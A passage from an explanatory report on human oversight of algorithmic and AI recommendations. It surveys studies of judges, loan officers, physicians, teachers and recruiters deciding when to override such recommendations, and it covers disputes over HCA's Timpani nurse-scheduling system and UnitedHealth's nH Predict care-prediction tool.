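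The two groups of judges were similar in years on the bench, age, sex and politics. The one notable difference was that skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The similarity in years on the bench suggests that experience alone did not teach judges when to override, possibly because they received so little feedback. Judges may hear about a new arrest after wrongly releasing someone, but they never find out when they have wrongly detained someone.

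*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines loans that officers at a small-business lender in China approved in 2024. An AI recommended whether to lend, how much and at what interest rate. An officer then interviewed the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision. On average, the officers' terms earned more than the AI's would have. Officers did better when their notes recorded information that was not easily available to the AI, such as whether the borrower's family would help, and worse when they came from the borrower's hometown or were working at the busiest hours.

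Halfway through the year, the company began to include the default rate on past loans in officers' evaluations. Afterwards, officers made better use of what they learned in interviews, and personal ties harmed their decisions less, but fatigue and distrust of the AI harmed them more. The change gave officers an incentive as well as information, so the study can't isolate the effect of feedback. It also covers only approved loans, so it can't show whether officers became too quick to refuse.

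Pressure without useful feedback may merely shift decisions in one direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual habits.

### Free discretion, limited overrides or none

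The best argument for letting professionals override freely is that nobody can list in advance all the facts that might matter. A rule that allows overrides only for new products would prevent a buyer from overriding after hearing that a competitor has stopped making an old product, which is a broken-leg case. The Chinese small-business lender tried full automation from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back, partly because it wanted to reach customers with less informative records. Chen and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta with suppliers who sell on credit. Suppliers with more freedom to depart from an automated recommendation reduced their credit risk more than others did.

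Algorithms still influence professionals who are free to overrule them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. She suggests that a recommendation changes how risky a decision is for the judge, presumably because a release is easier to defend when the algorithm supported it.

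The best argument for allowing no overrides comes from the bail study. Most judges there would have done better to follow the algorithm every time, and courts could have released more people with no increase in misconduct. Automation would also treat similar defendants alike. But it would discard the judgment of the best tenth of judges, and no one could catch a fault like the one that displayed false scores in Allegheny County. Whoever sets the cutoff would also have sole control over how many people are detained.

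A middle course is to allow overrides only where they are likely to help. Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, has tested this on a large scale. Its algorithm sets most discounts, and managers can replace them with deeper ones. The managers know about fashion trends that are not yet in the data. However, they must choose one discount for all countries, while the algorithm can set a different one for each. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ranked the managers' proposals by comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the predicted margin at the algorithm's price.

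In the first experiment, with 32,000 products in 12 countries, the company blocked a random selection of the proposed overrides that were predicted to do poorly, and profits rose. In the second, with 650,000 products in eight countries, it blocked proposed overrides of every quality. Revenue fell and profits did not change significantly, because the good overrides had been earning money. Blocking only the worst ones seemed to raise profits again, though this time the effect could be due to chance.

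This is the strongest evidence that a company can tell good overrides from bad ones before they take effect. But if the forecast behind the ranking misses a new trend, the ranking will undervalue the overrides that respond to that trend. Singh and colleagues' method of rating doctors by their agreement with a medical AI has a similar flaw.

Limiting overrides to certain people is harder, even where skill varies as much as it does among judges. Over nearly three and a half years, the court's judges handled an average of about 610 cases each and released about 500 of those defendants. If 16 percent of the released defendants got into trouble, chance alone could move a typical judge's rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction, more than the average gap of 2.4 points between judges and the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are too imprecise to rate most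 individual judges. They suggest teaching other judges what the skilled ones pay attention to, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail.

Limiting overrides by type of case takes less data, because a company can pool the decisions of all its staff. The car-parts chain could let its buyers decide about new products and leave old ones to the algorithm. It could keep testing that rule by following the buyers' decisions on old products in a few randomly chosen stores. A court can't run this kind of test because it can't jail people at random.

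## Physicians and teachers who accepted wrong AI judgments

Being allowed to override an output doesn't help people who don't notice that it is wrong. The bail judges and car-parts buyers mostly made the opposite mistake of rejecting too many good recommendations. To measure how often professionals accept bad recommendations, researchers have given physicians and teachers advice containing deliberate errors.

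### A heart-sound AI that got steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The group was fairly inexperienced, with 18 final-year medical students and 19 residents, who still work under supervision.

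The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 percent accurate when its developers tested it. Each physician then judged 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers had edited the AI's advice by hand so that it was right 90 percent of the time in the first block, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and never in the fourth. They had chosen recordings of similar difficulty for each block. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone badly wrong.

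The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Half of them gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly. This suggests that the bad advice caused most of the decline, rather than harder recordings or tiredness.

The AI was always wrong in the last block, so physicians could answer correctly only by overriding it. They did so 58 percent of the time and agreed with a wrong answer the other 42 percent, although they would have made some of those mistakes without the AI. A physician who realized the AI was always wrong could have got all ten answers right by reversing the AI's answers.

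After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants said, without being asked directly, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a change. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Evidently, people can correct many individual errors without noticing that the system as a whole has failed.

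Schlicker and colleagues offer two standards for successful oversight. The first is that the person and the AI together must do better than the AI alone. The physicians met this standard in the last three blocks, when the AI was poor, but not in the first block, when it was good. The second is that the pair must do no worse than the person alone. The physicians fell short of this in the last three blocks, where they caught many of the AI's errors but still diagnosed the recordings less accurately than they would have without it.

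This kind of laboratory test leaves out the patient, the vital signs and the time pressure of a clinic. The AI also got worse much faster than a real system probably would, which should have made the decline easier to notice.

Experience made no detectable difference, but only 11 of the participants were experienced physicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that gives clearer evidence about the effect of experience. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

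| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, but still got fewer than half of those mammograms right.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

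A popular remedy is cognitive forcing, which means designing the work so that people must think about a case before accepting the AI's answer. Usually they must commit to their own view first, because an answer seen at the start can act as an anchor and lead them to look for evidence that supports it. The 24 physicians who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's used this method, and they could revise their answer afterwards. The other 24 saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording.

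The physicians who committed first did not do better overall, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected them to. In the last block, they got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent in the other group. Because the groups were small, this is stronger evidence that committing first failed to help than that it does harm.

The physicians may have accepted wrong judgments because they seem to have doubted themselves when the AI disagreed with them more often. Their confidence in their own first answers fell over the experiment, although those answers were as accurate as before, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

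Some arithmetic shows why this was understandable. Suppose a physician is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *r*, and their errors are unrelated. With only two possible answers, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. The probability that the AI is the one that is wrong is

*q* = *h*(1 − *r*) / [*h*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *h*)].

Suppose the physician is right 80 percent of the time (*h* = 0.8, an invented figure), and let *q* be the chance that she is right when she and the AI disagree. If she believes the advertised 96 percent, *q* is only 0.14, and she should give way. If she knew that the AI's reliability had dropped to 60 percent, *q* would be 0.73, and she should keep her own answer. Cognitive forcing gives her an answer to compare with the AI's, but she still doesn't know the AI's reliability, *r*. Unless she learns the correct diagnoses, her main clue is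 the number of disagreements, which would rise from about three in the first block to four, five and then eight. She can't tell from that count alone whether she or the AI has got worse.

Seeing patients' outcomes may also not be enough to make physicians override a wrong AI judgment. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment, and physicians could see which patients recovered. The treatment worked equally well for all patients in one experiment and did not work for any in another. In both experiments, most physicians did not use the recoveries to override the classification.

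In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested cognitive forcing with 199 people online, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were shown a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they still accepted some. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this most. Those ratings are consistent with an analysis cited in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort.

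The meal planners needed to spot individual bad suggestions, whereas the physicians also needed to recognize that a system with an excellent record had become less reliable. The evidence available to the person may also matter. The hotline workers in Allegheny County also made a recommendation before seeing the score, but they had the allegation and the family's records, while the physicians had only a short recording, its picture and a few facts about the patient.

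### Teachers who let harsh grades stand

Heart sounds are hard to judge, but teachers could find the mistake in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) by counting. The researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, next to a list that marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect.

For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade of 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too generous. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI. Each teacher then entered a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3 points.

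| Proposed grade | Average error, "colleague" label | Average error, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the error on harsh grades was 0.30 points, or 22 percent, larger with the AI label. Without the adjustment, it was 0.20 points, or about 14 percent, larger. For generous grades, the difference between labels could be due to chance. Teachers corrected generous grades less fully than harsh ones, regardless of the label.

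Goulas and colleagues think a strict grade made the AI look competent. In their analysis, the grader's perceived ability accounts for about 73 percent of the effect. But teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

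The teachers rated AI as less fair and less accountable than a colleague, and on average they were slightly unwilling to let it grade. These views did not stop them from accepting its mistakes. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

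Since the list practically gave them the answer, some teachers may have seen the mistake and settled on a compromise between 5 and 8. The experiment can't distinguish these teachers from those who never counted. A school that wants to fix the problem would need to know which kind of teacher it has, because clearer evidence helps only those who missed the error.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyze data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The specialists chose that option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Yet only 15 percent mentioned the agent when they justified their choices, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than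 the agent's. Neither option was wrong, so the specialists made no error by agreeing. But if people leave the AI's influence out of their written reasons, an employer can't rely on those reasons to find out how closely they checked its advice.

### Explanations that discourage correct overrides

Many designers hope that an explanation will help reviewers find the flaw in a bad recommendation. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this with MIT Solve, a platform that runs competitions for social enterprises. They had 228 people screen 48 real entries to a health competition, each under two of three conditions: without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

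People with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. They followed recommendations based on subjective criteria 12 points more often when the AI gave a rationale. For objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference.

In a later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues reported that the rationales made people more likely to follow the AI but did not improve decisions more than recommendations alone did. A 2026 version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), goes further, concluding that rationales "suppress productive overrides," in which a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation. With rationales, people turned down more entries that an expert panel thought should advance.

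Overall agreement rates hid this effect. According to a summary by the consultancy Okoone, people agreed with the AI about 75 percent of the time with or without rationales, compared with 54 percent when they worked alone. The rationales mainly made people more likely to follow recommendations to reject. With rationales, people also let through fewer weak entries, which might justify the extra rejections in fraud detection but does not in a search for unusual ideas. The panel had only four experts, and nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded.

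The experiment also suggests that explanations can help attentive readers. Mouse tracking showed that people who clicked more on recommendations to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override them, especially when a rationale was included. The rationale may have given them something specific to check, or people who already disagreed may have clicked more.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that narrative explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI's predictions but hardly changed the accuracy of their decisions. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study with primary care physicians and laypeople in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

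People may catch more of an AI's mistakes when it gives a plain estimate of its chance of being right than when it gives a fluent explanation. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 37.5 percent of the mistakes with the estimate and 16.2 percent with the explanation. In a revised version of their paper, however, the researchers reported that the differences among the four kinds of support they tested narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

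Explanations seem most useful when they are easier to check than the original problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's answer. This fits the experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu, where an algorithm's reasons helped loan officers only if the officers had plenty of facts to check those reasons against.

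### Why a better system can weaken attention

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had already argued that people pay less attention as a system improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applicants less accurately than those with the poorer one. They also spent less time on each résumé and more often simply accepted the AI's choice.

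Dell'Acqua's explanation is that a good AI leaves a person with less to gain from her own effort. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *B* what the reviewer gains by catching an error, and *c* the effort of checking one output. If a check always finds the error, checking pays only when

*pB* > *c*.

If *c* is 1, *B* must exceed 10 when one output in ten is wrong, and 100 when one in a hundred is wrong. Research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, similarly concludes that as an AI becomes more reliable, an organization may have to pay more to motivate people to oversee it properly.

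This kind of inattention can be reasonable while errors stay rare and minor. It becomes dangerous if a rare error is serious, or if the system gets worse after the reviewer has stopped looking closely. A hospital can't solve this by telling physicians to be careful, because the instruction doesn't change *p*, *B* or *c*.

### Helping people notice errors

One remedy is to give reviewers evidence that does not depend on the AI's answer. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports MIT research in which people made worse decisions because they mistook repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. Suppose a radiologist misreads 20 percent of scans. An AI that misreads exactly the same scans is right 80 percent of the time, but it will never give a different reading when she is wrong. An AI that is right only 75 percent of the time, but whose errors are unrelated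 to hers, will correctly read three quarters of the scans she misreads.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, a slightly weaker AI can improve the team's performance if it is trained on information the person doesn't have. Training systems for this purpose is still a proposal, made by a researcher interviewed by MIT IDE. Giving people more information is simpler, and it helped the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues. A rationale written by the same model that made the recommendation is not independent evidence, however convincing it is.

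Hospitals and developers can also tell users when a system's reliability changes. Schlicker and colleagues recommend such central monitoring because a physician sees too few cases and has too little time to do it alone. They did not test it, since their participants heard at the start that the AI was 96 percent accurate and never received an update. A large decline is still easy to detect from confirmed diagnoses. An AI that is 96 percent accurate will make four or more errors in fewer than one in 2,000 sets of ten cases, so four errors in ten would be a clear warning. A decline from 96 to 90 percent would take about a hundred cases to detect.

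When confirmed diagnoses arrive late, cognitive forcing could help a hospital spot possible problems sooner, even if it doesn't improve individual decisions. If physicians record their own answers first, the hospital can track how often those answers differ from the AI's across the whole group. A rise for one physician may mean that physician is making more mistakes, but a rise across 50 physicians in the same week is more likely to come from the AI or a change in the patients.

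Employers can also test reviewers with known errors. UXmatters' *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends measuring complacency, and Okoone suggests checking whether staff catch errors managers have planted. The heart-sound, mammogram and grading experiments show that planted errors can reveal how much people miss, but none of them measured whether regular tests keep people alert.

Planted errors might give reviewers more reason to check. If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, checking is worthwhile only when catching an error is worth at least 100 times the effort of checking one output. Planting enough errors to raise the share to 5 percent lowers that threshold to 20 times, provided that reviewers get the same credit for catching a planted error as a real one. The planted errors should include both harsh and generous mistakes, because a school that tested its teachers only with generous grades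 would have missed the effect that Goulas and colleagues found. Someone must also withdraw every planted error before it reaches a student's record or a patient's treatment.

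## Nurse schedules and insurance reviews: who may override, and at what cost

A person who notices an automated system's mistake may lack the authority to correct it, or may be punished for trying. Two disputes in American health care are about this problem, one over software that schedules nurses and the other over software that predicts how long patients will need care after leaving the hospital. In each dispute, the company says that people make the final decisions, while its critics say that those people have little freedom in practice to depart from the software.

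### How Timpani builds a schedule

HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital company in the United States, worked with the data company Palantir to develop Timpani, a system that works out which shifts each nurse on a hospital unit will work. According to HCA's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), Timpani takes in thousands of items, such as nurses' skills, preferences and scheduling rules, and runs millions of scenarios to find the best schedule. It also uses predictions of how busy each unit will be. HCA introduced Timpani at nine sites in 2023 and had extended it to about 130 hospitals by May 2026.

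The system is supposed to save managers time and spread experienced nurses more evenly across shifts. An early account in Becker's Hospital Review, *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*, reported that it cut scheduling time from between 10 and 20 hours a month to one hour. Michael Schlosser, in *HCA Healthcare's strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence*, gives a more modest result of two to three hours per scheduling cycle. Both figures come from HCA, where Schlosser is the executive responsible for the technology program.

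Overriding a schedule differs from overriding a drug alert because a change for one nurse affects others. If a manager gives one nurse Sunday off, someone else must work that day or the unit will be short-staffed, which is a reason to limit local changes. A manager who edits the schedule may fix a real problem, but she may also favor the nurses she likes, which could undermine the fairness that HCA says Timpani brings to scheduling.

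### From the unit manager to an office in Nashville

A nurse can enter her preferences in a phone app before Timpani makes the schedule. Afterwards, she can ask for a change or trade shifts with a colleague. The dispute is mainly about who can grant a change.

At first, local managers reviewed the schedules. HCA's 2025 article quotes a nursing director in Tennessee who had reassured her team that she would check them for errors. Managers also made many changes. Schlosser said in KFF's interview *AI at Scale* (2026) that they had edited the schedules to look more like the ones they would have built themselves. The edits reduced the time HCA saved and made the spread of staff less even. He called Timpani "a little bit of a cautionary tale" and said the company had not recognized how much scheduling was part of the personal relationship between managers and their nurses.

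In the fall of 2026, nurses told Wired that some managers could edit the schedules at first, but that staff must now send problem shifts to a central team at HCA's headquarters in Nashville. They said the team reviews appeals without talking to staff directly. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarizes Wired's report. National Nurses United's *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026) had similarly alleged in April that HCA was replacing local managers with a central office in staffing decisions.

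HCA answers that nursing leaders, not the tool, make the final scheduling decisions. Both accounts could be true, because the reviewers in Nashville may be nursing leaders themselves, or a local leader may formally approve a schedule that she can no longer change. To settle the question, HCA would have to publish who can change a shift, how many appeals it receives and how many it grants. The union says HCA has rejected its requests for information. Palantir has emphasized that its customers are responsible for their own data, policies and decisions.

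If the nurses are right, HCA responded to frequent overrides by taking the power to override away from the people who used it. That would lower the override rate whether or not the schedules improved. When people repeatedly make the same corrections, Herrmann advises changing the system so that they no longer need to, and HCA says it keeps improving Timpani with nurses' feedback. A central team can also see staffing needs across many units, but it may not know why a particular shift matters to a particular nurse. Lee Barker, an HCA nurse in Missouri, told Wired about delaying a long-planned doctor's appointment because Timpani had assigned a shift that day and it was hard to find someone to trade with.

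### What the figures can and cannot settle

Wired heard similar complaints from six nurses at different locations. The two named in Bot Mutiny, Barker and Amber Retzloff, are leaders in National Nurses United, which represents about 10,000 of HCA's 100,000 nurses. Their accounts are good evidence that some nurses have serious problems with Timpani, but they can't show how common those problems are.

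Some of the HCA figures that seem to contradict the nurses cover requests for days off, not requests to work particular shifts. HCA reported in 2025 that it had met 98 percent of requests for days off, and it told Wired that nurses work, on average, 1 percent of the days they ask not to work, known as red days. Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, said she had requested 50 specific shifts over four months and that Timpani had assigned her different ones more than half the time.

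Even for red days, a low average can leave many nurses with a grievance. Barker said that within a year of Timpani's arrival, essentially every nurse at the facility had been scheduled on at least one. Suppose each red day carries the same independent probability *r* of a shift. A nurse with *n* red days then has a probability of

1 − (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*

of having to work at least one. If *r* is 1 percent and she marks 100 red days in a year, an invented number, the probability is 63 percent. If *r* is 3 percent at her hospital, it is 95 percent. HCA's average could therefore be correct even if Barker's account is too.

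The same caution applies to the claim about experience. Schlosser wrote that over 98 percent of schedules "include a mix of skill and experiences." Retzloff, who has worked at the bedside for ten years, described shifts on which all four of her colleagues were junior and she delayed care for the sickest patients to guide them. Depending on how HCA defines a mix, those shifts could count toward the 98 percent.

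The most serious allegations are that Timpani routinely schedules too few nurses, especially on Sundays, and may have harmed patients. Barker also said that several colleagues had quit over it and that workplace injuries had risen in its first 12 months. None of these accounts compares HCA's hospitals with similar ones that don't use Timpani, so they can't show that the software was the cause. HCA denies that it designed the tool to cut staffing in ways that hurt patients. Schlosser reports that Timpani has increased retention and reduced the use of expensive contract nurses, but his figures lack that comparison too.

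Some of these disputes may produce better evidence. The union of about 500 nurses at Barker's center has filed a grievance over scheduling preferences, which will probably go to arbitration. In July 2026 Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, sued the company. She alleges that HCA fired her for raising concerns about Timpani and that it routinely deleted the data behind the schedules, making them impossible to audit. HCA had not responded in court when Wired published its report. If HCA did delete the data, it also destroyed the evidence it needed to learn whether managers' changes had made the schedules better or worse. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reported plans for a December 2 protest in Tampa to demand that HCA end its contracts with Palantir.

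*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, opens with a nurse named Susan, who spends a week looking for someone able to override the scheduling system and ends up working a shift she had asked not to work. Susan is fictional, but Wells and Park based her on the experiences of real nurses. They also held focus groups to find out which AI tools nurses use. Susan's story illustrates a complaint, but it doesn't document a hospital where nobody could change the schedule. Wells and Park argue that such tools should be judged by how they shift power at work as well as by their technical performance.

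In a 2024 National Nurses United survey, 40 percent of nurses at facilities where automated systems predict patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgment (Advisory Board, 2024). This is only a rough guide to how often nurses lack authority over clinical software, because the question did not cover Timpani and a union's survey may attract nurses who are unhappy with their employer's technology.

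### nH Predict and the 1 percent target

A penalty allegedly discourages people from overriding nH Predict. The tool estimates how many days of care a patient will need after a hospital stay, for example in a rehabilitation center, by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. It comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. Insurers have used it for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal health insurance program for older Americans.

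Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, follows the family's complaint in his account of the decision.

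The evidence about the target is stronger because it comes from naviHealth's own documents, which the health news site STAT obtained. In 2023 the company wanted staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. According to Potter, staff who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor recommended.

A 1 percent margin on a predicted stay of 20 days is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. An employee with 50 such patients has 1,000 predicted days in all and can go over by 10. If one patient needs two extra weeks, she misses the target unless other patients leave earlier than predicted. She is formally free to override any single prediction, but each extra day she allows makes it harder to allow one for another patient.

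UnitedHealth says that the lawsuit has no merit and that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and says that it bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. A target of this kind is hard to reconcile with calling the tool just a guide, but it does not prove that any particular patient lost care because of the algorithm. A manager might have used the target to look for unusual caseloads, and some patients may have been ready to go home when the tool predicted.

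### The appeals and the lawsuit

In November 2023, the families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. Payerchin reported that month in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

The complaint alleges that patients won about 90 percent of appeals against denials involving nH Predict, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. News stories and social media posts often repeat the 90 percent figure as the tool's error rate. On the complaint's numbers, if 10,000 patients lost coverage, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the true error rate would be lower than 90 percent.

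An appeal is also an override, but the work and expense can fall on the patient. She may have to file it while recovering from an injury and pay for her care in the meantime. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests for prior approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of the denials, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed about one denial in ten. These figures do not measure how accurate the denials were overall. An insurer could count every denial that was not reversed as correct and report about 90 percent accuracy, while a critic who counted only appealed denials would report less than 20 percent.

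In February 2025 the Minnesota court dismissed most of the families' claims, including those based on state insurance law, because federal Medicare law takes precedence. It let them continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith. The company had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the families argue that it broke this promise by letting an algorithm decide. The central question is whether the staff and physicians actually made the decisions.

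As of late September 2026, the case was still going on, and the court had forced UnitedHealth to turn over internal information, according to Potter. That information could show how often staff departed from the predictions and what happened to those who did. The insurer Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. Cigna is defending a case about a different system, PxDx. The complaint alleges that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

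### California's requirement that a clinician decide

California has tried to prevent such decisions by law. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, also known as Senate Bill 1120, took effect on January 1, 2025. It applies to health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. Its main requirements are:

- Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may make that decision.
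- The clinician must consider the recommendation of the patient's own provider, the patient's medical history and her individual circumstances.
- The software must also take account of the individual patient's information, and may not rely solely on data about a group.
- The software may not supplant the decision-making of health care providers.
- The insurer must review the tool's performance periodically and let regulators inspect it.

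The second requirement matters most in giving the clinician real authority. A doctor who spends one second on each denial can't consider the patient's history, so a licensed person's signature alone does not satisfy the law. The ban on relying solely on group data would also prevent an insurer from ending someone's care just because similar patients had usually gone home by then.

The Act sets no minimum time for a review and does not mention targets or discipline for reviewers who disagree with the software. A regulator could argue that a 1 percent target makes the software supplant the clinician's judgment, but would first have to find out about the target. The Act also gives the decision to the insurer's clinician, whereas European law gives some people a right to demand human review. It would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because federal rules govern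 Medicare Advantage. Those rules also require insurers to consider each patient's circumstances.

In 2026 California adopted a law that, Bot Mutiny reports, bars employers from dismissing or punishing anyone on the basis of an AI's output alone and requires a person to review the case. The law would protect a reviewer whom software dismissed automatically, but it might not protect one whose human manager disciplined her for straying too far from a prediction.

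### Managers who penalized people for rejecting AI advice

Managers can discourage overrides even without a formal target. In a controlled experiment by researchers at ESMT Berlin and the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management, managers set bonuses for people who made decisions with AI advice. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports that managers paid lower bonuses to people who used their own judgment instead of following the advice, even when those people had put in more effort and reached a better decision.

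The researchers conclude that fear of such penalties makes employees rely too much on AI. This is plausible and fits what happened at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where some workers believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides and went along with scores they doubted. TechRadar does not report the number of participants or the size of the pay cut, so the experiment is stronger evidence that such penalties can occur than that they are large. Managers in a real company may also know more about an employee's reasons than managers in the experiment did.

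A manager may understandably want to pay employees less when they reject the advice, because she can't easily tell from one case whether they acted on real knowledge or overconfidence. The bail judges mostly made things worse when they departed from the algorithm, so a court would have had good evidence for discouraging them from doing so. But a penalty that ignores results discourages skilled judges as well as unskilled ones.

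### Workers who relied less on AI when someone could see it

David Almog's field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* found pressure in the opposite direction. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labor market, to sort images into categories for $10. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. They knew that 30 percent of them would be offered the same job again at double the pay, and that a human resources specialist would rate them to guide the choice.

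Almog randomly varied what the specialist could see. For one group of workers, she saw only how accurate each worker's final answers were. For another, she also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's recommendation. He told the workers what she would see and that she had been instructed to rate them on how accurate they were likely to be in the same task, again with AI help, so they had no obvious reason to hide their use of it.

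Workers still used the AI less when their switches to its answer were visible, switching in 26.2 percent of cases compared with 30.5 percent when switching was private. Their final accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent, or about 63 fewer correct answers for every 100 fewer switches. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they did not get better at choosing which recommendations to accept.

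In a third group, Almog told workers that the specialist knew they all had strong records on the platform, but this did not help. Workers seem to have feared that accepting AI advice would make them look unsure of their judgment. After the task, they chose whether their public feedback should emphasize effort, skill or confidence in their judgment. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal how much they had used the AI.

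Their fear had some basis. Almog later rehired some of the workers and asked them to rate one another. Their pay depended on the future accuracy of the person they were paired with, and a high rating made a pairing more likely. They still marked people down for using AI, and switching to its answer three more times lowered a person's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. These were freelancers judging each other on a half-hour job, and a hospital department where everyone uses the same tool every day may have different norms.

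### How blame can push in both directions

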